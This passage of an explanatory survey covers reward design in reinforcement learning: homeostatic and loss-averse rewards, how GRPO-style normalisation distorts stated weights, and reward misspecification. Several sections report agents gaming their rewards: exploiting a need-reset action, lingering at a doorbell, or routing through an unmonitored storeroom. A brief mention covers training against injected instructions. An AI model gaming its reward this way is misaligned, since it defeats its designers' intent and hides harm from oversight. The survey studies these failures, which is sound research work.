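Diminishing returns also make the agent averse to risk, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. For the agent that is 6 units short, a guaranteed 3 units of food is worth 36 − 9 = 27, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth 18 on average.

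The root makes the reward for meeting one need depend on how far off the others are. If the hungry agent is also 8 units short of water, the same meal is worth about 7.5 instead of 20. This may be realistic for animals, but it can weaken the training signal when one need is far out of range, as in Dulberg and colleagues' test. A plain sum of squares avoids this because each need contributes separately.

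Without discounting, the rewards for a whole day add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that nearly starves and then eats in the evening earns as much as one that stays well fed all day. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any discount factor below 1, maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of the drive over time, so relieving a need sooner is better.

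The same reward follows from a more general theory. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents that observe a running total, called a stock, and finds that Keramati and Gutkin's reward is the one that turns these agents' problem into ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A loss-averse curve against a threshold

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a curve that treats losses much more seriously than gains. They call it split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA:

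f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

The agent adds up f(x) across its goals and chooses the action with the highest total. This is a soft form of maximin, the rule of maximizing the score of the lowest-scoring goal. A loss of 1 on one goal scores −1.72, so it takes a gain of about 4.6 on another goal to offset it.

The agent learns a separate value estimate for each goal and applies the curve to those estimates, not to the rewards. The curve therefore balances the goals but doesn't make the agent averse to variance within a single goal. A guaranteed loss of 3 and an even chance of losing 0 or 6 have the same estimate, and so the same score.

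Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a thresholded agent, which first brings expected damage within a limit and then maximises the task reward. All the agents received one reward for the task and another for their impact on the surroundings. They learned four tasks in small grid worlds:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers two bottles and may drop one on the way if it carries both at once. Dropped bottles break.
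- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up dropped bottles.
- In Sokoban, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer route that keeps the move reversible.
- In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut through doors, which it should close behind it.

The researchers scored the agents on the task reward minus penalties that the agents never saw, such as 50 for each bottle left on the floor. Each cell in the table gives the average score during 5,000 episodes of learning and then the score after learning. The averages cover 100 repetitions.

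| Task | SFELLA | Thresholded | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.5, then 36.0 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 1.5, then 27.4 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.0, then 43.6 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.8, then 43.7 |
| Doors | 4.4, then 43.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | −0.5, then 25.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3, then 4.4 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −15.0, then −4.0 |

SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded agent on three tasks, but its final performance was no better on any of them. The clearest gain was in BreakableBottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stalled while carrying two bottles because it rated every way of finishing as too risky. SFELLA did much worse in Sokoban, and the plain sum did slightly better than both SFELLA and the thresholded agent in UnbreakableBottles, where mistakes are easy to undo.

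Smith and colleagues also compared SFELLA with an earlier curve, −e^(−x), on which gains level off almost completely. They used an endless task in which an agent gathers food and drink. Agents using either curve kept the two resources in balance, while an agent that simply added its rewards together settled on just one. The researchers then added gold, which the agent never used up. When a visit to the gold yielded 16 times as much as in the first setting, the SFELLA agent gave up only a little food and drink to spend about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there, compared with 40 for the agent using the older curve.

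With the older curve, the agent visited the gold most often when each visit yielded an intermediate amount, and less often when each visit yielded more. Raising a reward to encourage an activity can therefore reduce that activity, because the agent has enough after fewer visits.

### When an agent can satisfy its needs directly

Homeostatic rewards are bounded, since an agent cannot relieve more need than it has. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this bound stops agents from exploiting them. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the task reward, they received a homeostatic reward based on three needs, which rose over time and fell when the agent saw something new, picked up an object or changed a door's state. This reward was the reduction in the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the most an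 agent could earn from them in an episode was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

In the main setting, 11 of 20 training runs solved the task with the task reward alone, and all 20 did with the needs added. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero, and only 1 of 20 runs solved it. Across four settings, the action cut successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2. In a second task, successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to none.

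The agents would still have earned more by completing the task. On 200 sampled layouts, an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then reached the goal would have earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7, almost all of it from their needs. Their behaviour remained close to random, and in the main setting they used the reset on only 6% of steps.

Diminishing rewards probably explain part of this. Picking up the key earns 0.25 when the need for an object is 0.5, but only about 0.004 ten steps after a reset, because needs grow by 1/160 per step. Even occasional resets would therefore remove most of the reward that had guided successful agents towards the key and the door.

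A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3. Even though the reward already had a cap, the designer still had to set a large enough penalty for the shortcut.

Faster-growing needs also led agents to relieve the same needs repeatedly, mainly by dropping and picking up the key. Of 20 runs, 18 ended this way when needs grew by 1/30 per step, and none did at 1/160. At 1/20, the repetition kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents lost more than a point per episode because of their needs. The habit didn't persist in the second task.

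Metoyer also found that needs that return after being satisfied gave no gain in speed over needs that stay satisfied, so the benefit came mainly from the one-off rewards for the key and the door. Nine of the study's 23 hypotheses made in advance failed, including the prediction that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1.

### Units, zero points and steep curves

A weighted sum depends on the units of measurement, but a designer can correct for a change of units by changing the weight. The same is true of a squared penalty, since doubling every measurement multiplies the penalty by four. A new weight can't correct for a change of units in an exponential or logarithmic curve, because the curve changes shape. With SFELLA, a gain of 4.6 offsets a loss of 1, but offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. If a designer records the same damage in units a third as large,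 a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 3, and an ordinary trade-off becomes a near-absolute ban.

Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the values in their tasks ranged much more widely. In Sokoban, multiplying the impact reward by 10 raised SFELLA's final score from 4.4 to 40, level with the thresholded agent, so its poor result there was largely due to scale. In BreakableBottles, dividing the impact reward by 10 lowered SFELLA's final score from 36 to 16. The logarithm did help when the task reward was made 100 times larger, as SFELLA still scored 36 in BreakableBottles while the plain sum fell to 16.

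The zero point matters because SFELLA changes shape there. Moving from −1 to 0 adds 1.72 to the score, but moving from 0 to 1 adds only 0.69. If a designer adds 1 to every value of one goal, the move from −1 to 0 becomes a move from 0 to 1 and adds less than half as much to the score.

Another of Smith and colleagues' curves penalised cleaning up just like making a mess. It subtracted the square of the impact value, on the assumption that the value was never positive. But the impact reward measured changes in damage, so cleaning up gave a positive value. As a result, the curve did no better than a plain sum in BreakableBottles and Doors. It would need a measure of current damage, which is zero when nothing is wrong.

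Smith and colleagues propose rescaling each goal so that its average distance from zero is 1, but they didn't test this. They also warn that with many goals, nearly every action may harm at least one, and a loss-averse agent may then do nothing. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would choose and leaves no other usable plan.

Steep curves also make learning harder. At x = −10, SFELLA gives about −22,000, and an error of 1 in the estimate of x can change that value by nearly 38,000. When Smith and colleagues made the impact reward 100 times larger, SFELLA's average score while learning BreakableBottles fell from 6.5 to −3.5, although it still reached 36 by the end. The plain sum's score during learning rose from 1.5 to 6.1, so the larger reward alone doesn't explain SFELLA's drop.

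If the curve is part of the reward, the network must also learn to predict these extreme values, which can disrupt training just as huge fixed penalties do. A common remedy is to square small breaches and increase the penalty linearly beyond a chosen size. If the linear part starts at 10 and keeps the square's slope at that point, a breach of 100 is penalized 1,900 points instead of 10,000. But the network then gains no more from reducing the worst of several large breaches than from reducing another, since cutting a breach by 1 lowers the penalty by 20 points whether the breach is 50 or 100.

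## Why can training depart from the stated weights?

A vase penalty of 50 makes the long route the delivery robot's best policy, but the algorithm processes that penalty before using it to update the network. It adds the penalty to the other reward components, may clip or rescale the total, and then subtracts a baseline to get the advantage used in the update. Multiplying every reward by the same constant keeps the designer's ratios, but many algorithms use a multiplier that varies between rewards or situations, and this can change which goal takes priority.

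### Clipping and rescaling in Atari games

DeepMind's early Atari agents, published in 2013 and 2015, learned games with very different scoring systems. The researchers limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that they could use the same training settings for every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth 200 both earned a reward of 1, so the reward no longer favored the ghost.

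Clipping would make staying docked the delivery robot's best option. A short trip would earn −1 for each of the first three steps and 1 for the last, a total of −2, and a long trip would earn a total of −6. If the robot did go out, breaking a vase along the way would not lower its total reward, because that step would already earn −1.

PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, rescales the targets of the value network instead. It tracks the mean and spread of the returns and trains the network to predict returns normalized by them. A later version trained one network on many Atari games, with separate statistics for each game, so that games with scores in the thousands did not dominate the shared parameters. It scales every reward within a game by the same factor, so a ghost is still worth 20 pellets, but the size of one game's rewards relative to another's no longer matters.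 The researchers wanted this because points in different games aren't comparable, but a designer who uses reward sizes to set priorities would not.

### How GRPO shrinks a large penalty

In a group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO gives an answer with reward R an advantage of

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Subtracting the mean provides the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates to a manageable size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive, while tiny ones can make them vanish. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size. If a fraction p of answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a problem where half the answers are right and about 0.1 for a harder one where 1% are.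 Dividing by it therefore makes the difference between right and wrong count about five times as much on the harder problem.

The division also removes information about size. With two answers, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so rewards of (0, −1) and (0, −1000) both give advantages of (0.707, −0.707).

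Larger groups keep a little more information. Suppose a group contains two right answers that score 1, a wrong one that scores 0 and a harmful one that receives a penalty:

| Reward for the harmful answer | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of the wrong answer | Advantage of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.783 | −0.261 | −1.306 |
| −10 | 0.560 | 0.374 | −1.494 |
| −1000 | 0.501 | 0.499 | −1.500 |

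Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 discourages the harmful answer only 15% more. It has a much larger effect on the wrong answer, which training now encourages almost as strongly as the right ones. In general, no advantage among n values can be larger than (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for a group of four (Wang, 2026, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*).

This limit matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a language model can answer cautiously and be right 50% of the time, or answer boldly and be right 60% of the time but cause a disaster, scored −1,000, once in a thousand answers. The bold style gains 0.1 points per answer through accuracy under the stated rewards but loses 1 point through disasters, so the cautious style is much better. But in a group of four, being right rather than wrong raises an answer's advantage by about 1.4 on average, so the bold style gains about 0.14 per answer.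 A disaster can lower the advantage by at most 3, from 1.5 to −1.5, for an average loss of at most 0.003 per answer. GRPO therefore trains the model to answer boldly, and increasing the penalty would not change that.

### Small rewards in groups where every answer fails

Within a group, GRPO divides every total by the same number, so the designer's weights still set the direction of that group's update. The distortion arises between groups, because a group with nearly equal totals has a small divisor, which scales up its update relative to those of other groups.

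Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, and two of them earn 0.01 for tidy formatting. Those two get an advantage of 0.866 and the other two get −0.866, the same values as if the first two were right and the others wrong. Cutting the formatting reward to 0.001 leaves these advantages unchanged.

Wang, an independent researcher, found that this effect can destroy a skill. He trained language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. Success earned 10 and failure earned 0. At each step, the agent also predicted its next observation and earned an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, or 1% of the reward for success. Yet in every ALFWorld run that kept the extra reward and the usual division, the predictions became almost perfect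 and the success rate fell to about zero.

In a group where every attempt fails, the extra reward can account for most of the remaining variation. If λ is its coefficient, s an attempt's prediction score and σ the standard deviation of those scores, the advantage is roughly

λ·(s − group mean of s) / (λ·σ)

and λ cancels. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in every case, with no trend, and the final success rate was never above 1%. (These advantages could exceed 1.5 because the software normalised up to 200 individual steps together.) When Wang removed only the division, agents did as well as those trained without the extra reward. This is one researcher's preprint, but changing a single factor makes a good case that the division caused the collapse.

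Other experiments on removing the division have had mixed results. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the division gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the differences in quality are much larger in the first group. In the paper's test with graded rewards, a model trained without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the division magnifies noise when scores are unreliable and close together. Removing it improved the quality and variety of answers scored by a learned reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division also makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes.

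### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but changes when it happens. The paper starts with a group of two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages, −0.707 and 0.707, to groups with totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). An answer that beats the other on both goals therefore gets the same advantage as one that beats it on a single goal.

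Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each component within the group and then adds the results:

A = w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + … + wₙ·Aₙ

Totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of −0.707 and 0.707, but (0, 2) now gives −1.414 and 1.414. GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

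In the group with the harmful answer, GDPO preserves the difference between right and wrong answers. If correctness and the penalty are separate components, the right answers get an advantage of 1.37, the wrong one −0.37 and the harmful one −2.37. But these advantages are the same whether the penalty is 1, 10 or 1,000, because its size cancels when GDPO normalises that component. A designer who wants avoiding harm to count for more has to raise the penalty's weight w, which GDPO applies after normalising.

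Separate normalisation also introduces preferences that the designer never stated. Suppose one of four answers is right but long, two are wrong but short, and the last is wrong and long. Being right and being short each earn 1, so the first three answers all total 1, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the right answer and 0.37 to each short one, because being right is rarer in this group. If two answers were right but long and only one was wrong but short, with the last unchanged, GDPO would favour the short one. *BalCapRL* proves that answers with equal weighted totals can generally get different advantages under separate normalisation, and presents this as extra information for training. That information can be useful, but separate normalisation also makes how much each quality counts relative to the other depend on how common each is in the group.

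Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes commands for outside software. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and a correct format earned 1. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
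| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, so it dominated the updates once groups that differed only in format no longer got a boost.

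Tests by other researchers support GDPO only in part. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained the same two models on a similar tool-calling task and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO at 1.5B (33.8% versus 32.6%) but lower at 3B (35.6% versus 36.3%). *CorrGRPO* reports that on programming tasks with seven reward components, the two methods had almost equal averages on models up to 3B, and GDPO led by 1.6 percentage points at 7B.

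The rewards in Liu and colleagues' mathematics test competed more directly. A correct answer earned 1, and so did any answer of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% too long | 29.4%, 6.5% too long |
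| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% too long | 56.9%, 0.1% too long |

GDPO beat GRPO on both goals for all three models, and its accuracy on the smallest was 6.3 percentage points higher. Training shortened the answers but left every model less accurate on AIME than before. Across five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, while its accuracy was higher in 10, lower in four and tied in one.

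In the training curves, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps with either method, while its correctness score dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did, and with GRPO correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

### When changing a weight barely changes behaviour

A designer who values correctness more than length would normally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by keeping the correctness weight at 1 and setting the length weight to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. On AIME, lowering the length weight to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently produce more overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

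Liu and colleagues attribute the departure from the stated weights to the goals' differing difficulty. The model can learn to write short answers much faster than it can learn to solve hard problems, so it concentrates on brevity whatever the weights.

The stated exchange rate could explain much of the result without any failure of training. With a length weight of w, a long answer earns more on average only if it raises the chance of being right by more than w. That is impossible at w = 1, requires a gain of more than 50 percentage points at w = 0.5, and requires more than 25 at w = 0.25. If few problems offer a gain of 50 points, even a perfect learner would hardly change its behaviour until the weight was well below 0.5. The delivery robot behaves in the same way when its vase penalty rises from 5 to 40. These thresholds are for the stated reward, and GDPO's would differ because it applies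 the weights after normalising.

### Paying for shortness only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues address this with a conditional reward, which gives credit for staying within the length limit only if the answer is also correct. The table shows the 7B model's results on AIME with both weights at 1. Before this training, the model was right 55.4% of the time and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

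| Which short answers earn the length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
| Only correct ones | 53.3%, 29.2% too long | 57.7%, 12.3% too long |

With the conditional reward, GDPO surpassed the untrained model's accuracy. It scored 4.6 percentage points higher than with the ordinary length reward, which is equivalent to between one and two of AIME's 30 problems. But about one answer in eight was too long, compared with one in 500 before. On MATH, whose problems are easier, the share of overlong answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%, and accuracy did not change.

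The conditional reward works partly because it changes the goal. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving a problem with a short answer and a 50% chance with a long one. Under the ordinary reward, the short answer earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 on average and the long one earns 0.5. Under the conditional reward, the short answer earns 2 only when it is right, or 0.4 on average, so the long answer is better because it still earns 0.5. In general, the conditional reward with equal weights favours a long answer if the extra length more than doubles the chance of being right.

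The conditional reward also removes a way to earn points without solving anything. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero, so the division has no small length differences to magnify.

After this change, the weights had more predictable effects. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers with both methods. For programming, Liu and colleagues also combined a conditional length reward with rewards for passing tests and for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, with fewer bugs and overlong answers.

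### When training sets the weights through limits

A designer can also set a minimum for correctness and let a Lagrange multiplier adjust its weight, as with the robot's cap on broken vases. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's division interferes with this method. If the algorithm adds the components before normalising, the weight that effectively applies to each normalised component is

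λ·(standard deviation of the component) / (standard deviation of the total)

Raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation of the total reward, so it also changes the effective weights of all the other goals. Girgis and colleagues normalise each component before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights.

They tested both orders on a driving benchmark with a 3B model. When the algorithm added the components first, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed that target and kept improving its progress along the route. When the algorithm normalised first, the car responded quickly to the multipliers. In a small grid world, adding first instead made the agent more cautious than necessary. It almost never touched lava or ran its battery low, although the limits allowed each in 1% of cases and the multipliers were small.

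In their test on school mathematics problems, the main reward was for short answers, with minimums for correctness, format and whole-number answers. With a 7B model, constrained GRPO got 73.1% of answers right, averaging 120 tokens, when the rewards were added before normalising, and 88.7% right, averaging 257 tokens, when they were normalised first. GDPO got 76.8% right with 127 tokens, but it had no required level of correctness, so the comparison partly reflects different goals. A constrained version of PPO did about as well as the better constrained GRPO version, with 89.1% right and 328 tokens.

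### Reducing the weight of goals the model has mastered

Separate normalisation can give too much influence to a goal that the model has nearly mastered. If almost every answer has a perfect format score, the tiny remaining differences may be noise, but dividing by their standard deviation makes them as large as real differences on a harder goal. This noise can reverse the ranking of two answers, as He and colleagues point out. Adding rewards before normalising has a similar problem when the differences on the harder goal are still small.

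Their stage-aware weighting (SAW) gives each component a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a reward of 0 or 1, this ratio is 1 when half the answers succeed and about 0.1 when 99% do. On the tool-calling task, SAW raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two models and two training methods. The gains are small, and He and colleagues averaged them over repeated evaluations, which doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

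*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* measures how much room for improvement is left. If s is a component's average reward as a share of its possible range, its weight becomes

w·(1 − s)^κ

where κ sets the strength of the adjustment (the paper calls it γ). With κ = 1, a length reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 50% keeps half. Compared with GDPO on models of 3B and 7B, this saturation-aware method was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%. It produced more overlong answers in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7%. Each setting had only one training run.

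A second experiment used several training runs per method, with rewards for correct and short answers. The table shows a 7B model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware | 49.9% | 856 |

Both forms of reweighting were much more accurate than fixed weights, but they also allowed longer answers than GDPO. The 2.5-point difference between the two forms is not much larger than the standard deviation across training runs, which was about 2 points for each method. The saturation-aware method's developers ran all these comparisons themselves.

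Reducing the weight of a mastered goal makes sense for format or length, but it can be dangerous for safety. Suppose the delivery robot completes 99% of its trips without breaking a vase and delivers half its parcels on time. With κ = 1 and equal starting weights, avoiding vases keeps 1% of its weight and punctuality keeps 50%. This fiftyfold difference is much larger than the roughly fivefold boost that normalisation gives to a failure this rare. Training would do little to prevent the remaining breakages, even if that was the designer's top priority. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges that nothing in the method requires a model to preserve goals it has already learned. SAW lets a designer multiply its automatic weights by fixed priorities, which would help if the designer made the safety priority large enough.

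### Keeping the weights and changing the step size

*CorrGRPO* keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor, from the total's standard deviation to the square root of the sum of the correlations between all pairs of components, including each component's correlation of 1 with itself. All answers in a group still share the same divisor, so the designer's weights still set the direction of each group's update. The divisor varies between groups, so it can still distort the weights across groups, as under GRPO.

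The new divisor doesn't grow with the size of a penalty. In the group with the harmful answer and a penalty of 1,000, the right answers' advantage is 0.56 higher than the wrong answer's, compared with 0.002 higher under GRPO. But the harmful answer's advantage is about −423, which is large enough to make updates too aggressive again unless something else limits them.

The paper's tests used models from 0.5B to 8B and much smaller rewards. On programming tasks, *CorrGRPO* reports higher average accuracy with the new divisor than with GRPO or GDPO at all four model sizes. At 7B, the averages were 51.5%, 47.3% and 48.9%, respectively. Another test rewarded agents equally for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Before this training, a 7B model completed 64.8% of tasks on a separate benchmark without attacks. This fell to 30.0% after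 training with GRPO, but only to 59.8% with the new divisor.

Some of the improvement in programming may come from smaller updates rather than a better balance between goals. The seven components had weights between 0.05 and 0.6, so the new divisor was probably larger than GRPO's in most groups. Smaller updates might also explain why the models' answers often stayed varied for longer during training. Comparing the method with GRPO at several lower learning rates would help separate the two explanations.

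## What happens when one part of the reward measures its goal badly?

Suppose the delivery robot's designer sets the vase penalty to 50, which should make the long route best. But the camera that detects breakages misses 60% of them, so the robot loses an average of only 20 points per broken vase and takes the short route. If the camera misses the same share everywhere, the designer can fix this by raising the penalty to 125.

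Now suppose the camera catches every breakage except those in the storeroom. A route through the storeroom takes 4 steps and breaks a vase on 30% of trips. The robot loses no points for those vases, so the storeroom route returns 6 at any penalty, and raising the penalty can only lower the returns of the other routes. The robot then breaks three times as many vases as it would on the short route. No vase penalty can fix this, because the robot can choose a route where its damage isn't measured.

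### When the reward leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it does harm to optimise a reward that omits part of what people want. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, and the reward depends on only some of them. Their main assumptions are:

- People's utility rises with every attribute, and the reward rises with every attribute it includes.
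- Resources are limited, so past some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The agent eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

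Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the rewarded pair, revenue and engagement quality, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls back to 16, when the rewarded pair is at 7 and the other two are at 1. If no attribute can go below zero, utility ends at about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero.

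The loss can be far larger when the omitted attributes can keep falling. Suppose speed a and care b must satisfy a + b ≤ 0, and utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). At a = b = 0, utility is −2. An agent rewarded only for speed soon reaches a = 3 and b = −3, where utility is about −20. At a = 10 and b = −10, utility is about −22,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. This roughly means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. If compactness fails, some incomplete reward can be maximised without such a loss. With a utility of a + b, for instance, each unit of speed makes up for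 the unit of care it displaces.

The theorem covers every continuous reward that rises with the included attributes, so no choice of positive weights on those attributes avoids the loss. But the theorem describes where optimisation ends, and real training may stop much earlier. In the recommender example, a designer who stopped training at the right moment would get the best possible result.

They also examine two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable reward rises only when utility does. But it is hard to prevent changes to a long and partly unknown list of attributes. Alternatively, people can keep changing the reward so that it always includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, those are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designer should stop.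 This works if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and wastes nothing. If the agent might destroy diversity for no gain in revenue, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward can also fail because it includes something that people value only as a step towards something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small amount of this can be enough to make a reward fail. Its example has three states, which fit a version of the delivery robot. The robot earns nothing while it waits for an order, which arrives with probability ε at each step. It then rings the customer's doorbell, which loses 1 point, hands over the parcel for M points and goes back to waiting. It can also stay at the door and ring again.

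With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a delivery cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer changes the reward for ringing from −1 to +1, because ringing leads to deliveries. Delivering parcels now earns 101 points per cycle, or 0.99 per step, but standing at the door and ringing forever earns 1 per step, so it is the best policy under the new reward. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

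An extended version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives the general condition. If waiting earns nothing, the robot stays at the door whenever the reward for ringing exceeds ε·M/(1 + ε). This threshold is 0.99 here but drops to 0.1 if orders are ten times rarer, so a reward for ringing that is harmless in a busy building can keep the robot at the door in a quiet one.

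Marklund and colleagues also consider rewards that mix the true reward r with the value V of each state, which measures the future reward it leads to:

(1 − β)·r + β·V

In the doorbell example, a β of only about 2% is enough to make the robot ring forever. Any fixed share of V, however small, provably leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Learned rewards can contain a lot of V. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, even if neither clip reaches it. The standard method of learning a reward from these choices assumes that people judge only what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state and people also take the future into account, the learned reward is V plus a constant.

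An agent trained in 2018 on a learned reward for the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a different model of people's choices, which adds the value of a clip's last state to the rewards within the clip and learns both the value and the rewards from the data. In principle, the designer can then train the agent on the reward alone.

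The theorem about small shares applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems where agents can rarely revisit the states that people really want but can easily linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. Potential-based shaping would prevent the problem at the door, but learned rewards don't generally have that form.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulated worlds

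Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared wrong weights with other flaws in the reward. They trained agents to control self-driving cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, play the Atari game Riverraid and give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. For each task, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more flawed versions, called proxies, and trained agents only on the proxies.

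They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A proxy can give the right goals the wrong weights, measure a goal with the wrong quantity, or measure the right quantity in only part of the world. The table shows which proxies lowered the true reward.

| World | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
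| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Coverage | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | Weight | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes, gradually |

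Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and the other flaws did in four of five. Nine cases are too few to establish a firm rate, since the result depends on how wrong the researchers made each weight. The paper reports that training longer on a Riverraid proxy that underweighted smoothness eventually lowered the true reward, although its table lists that flaw as harmless.

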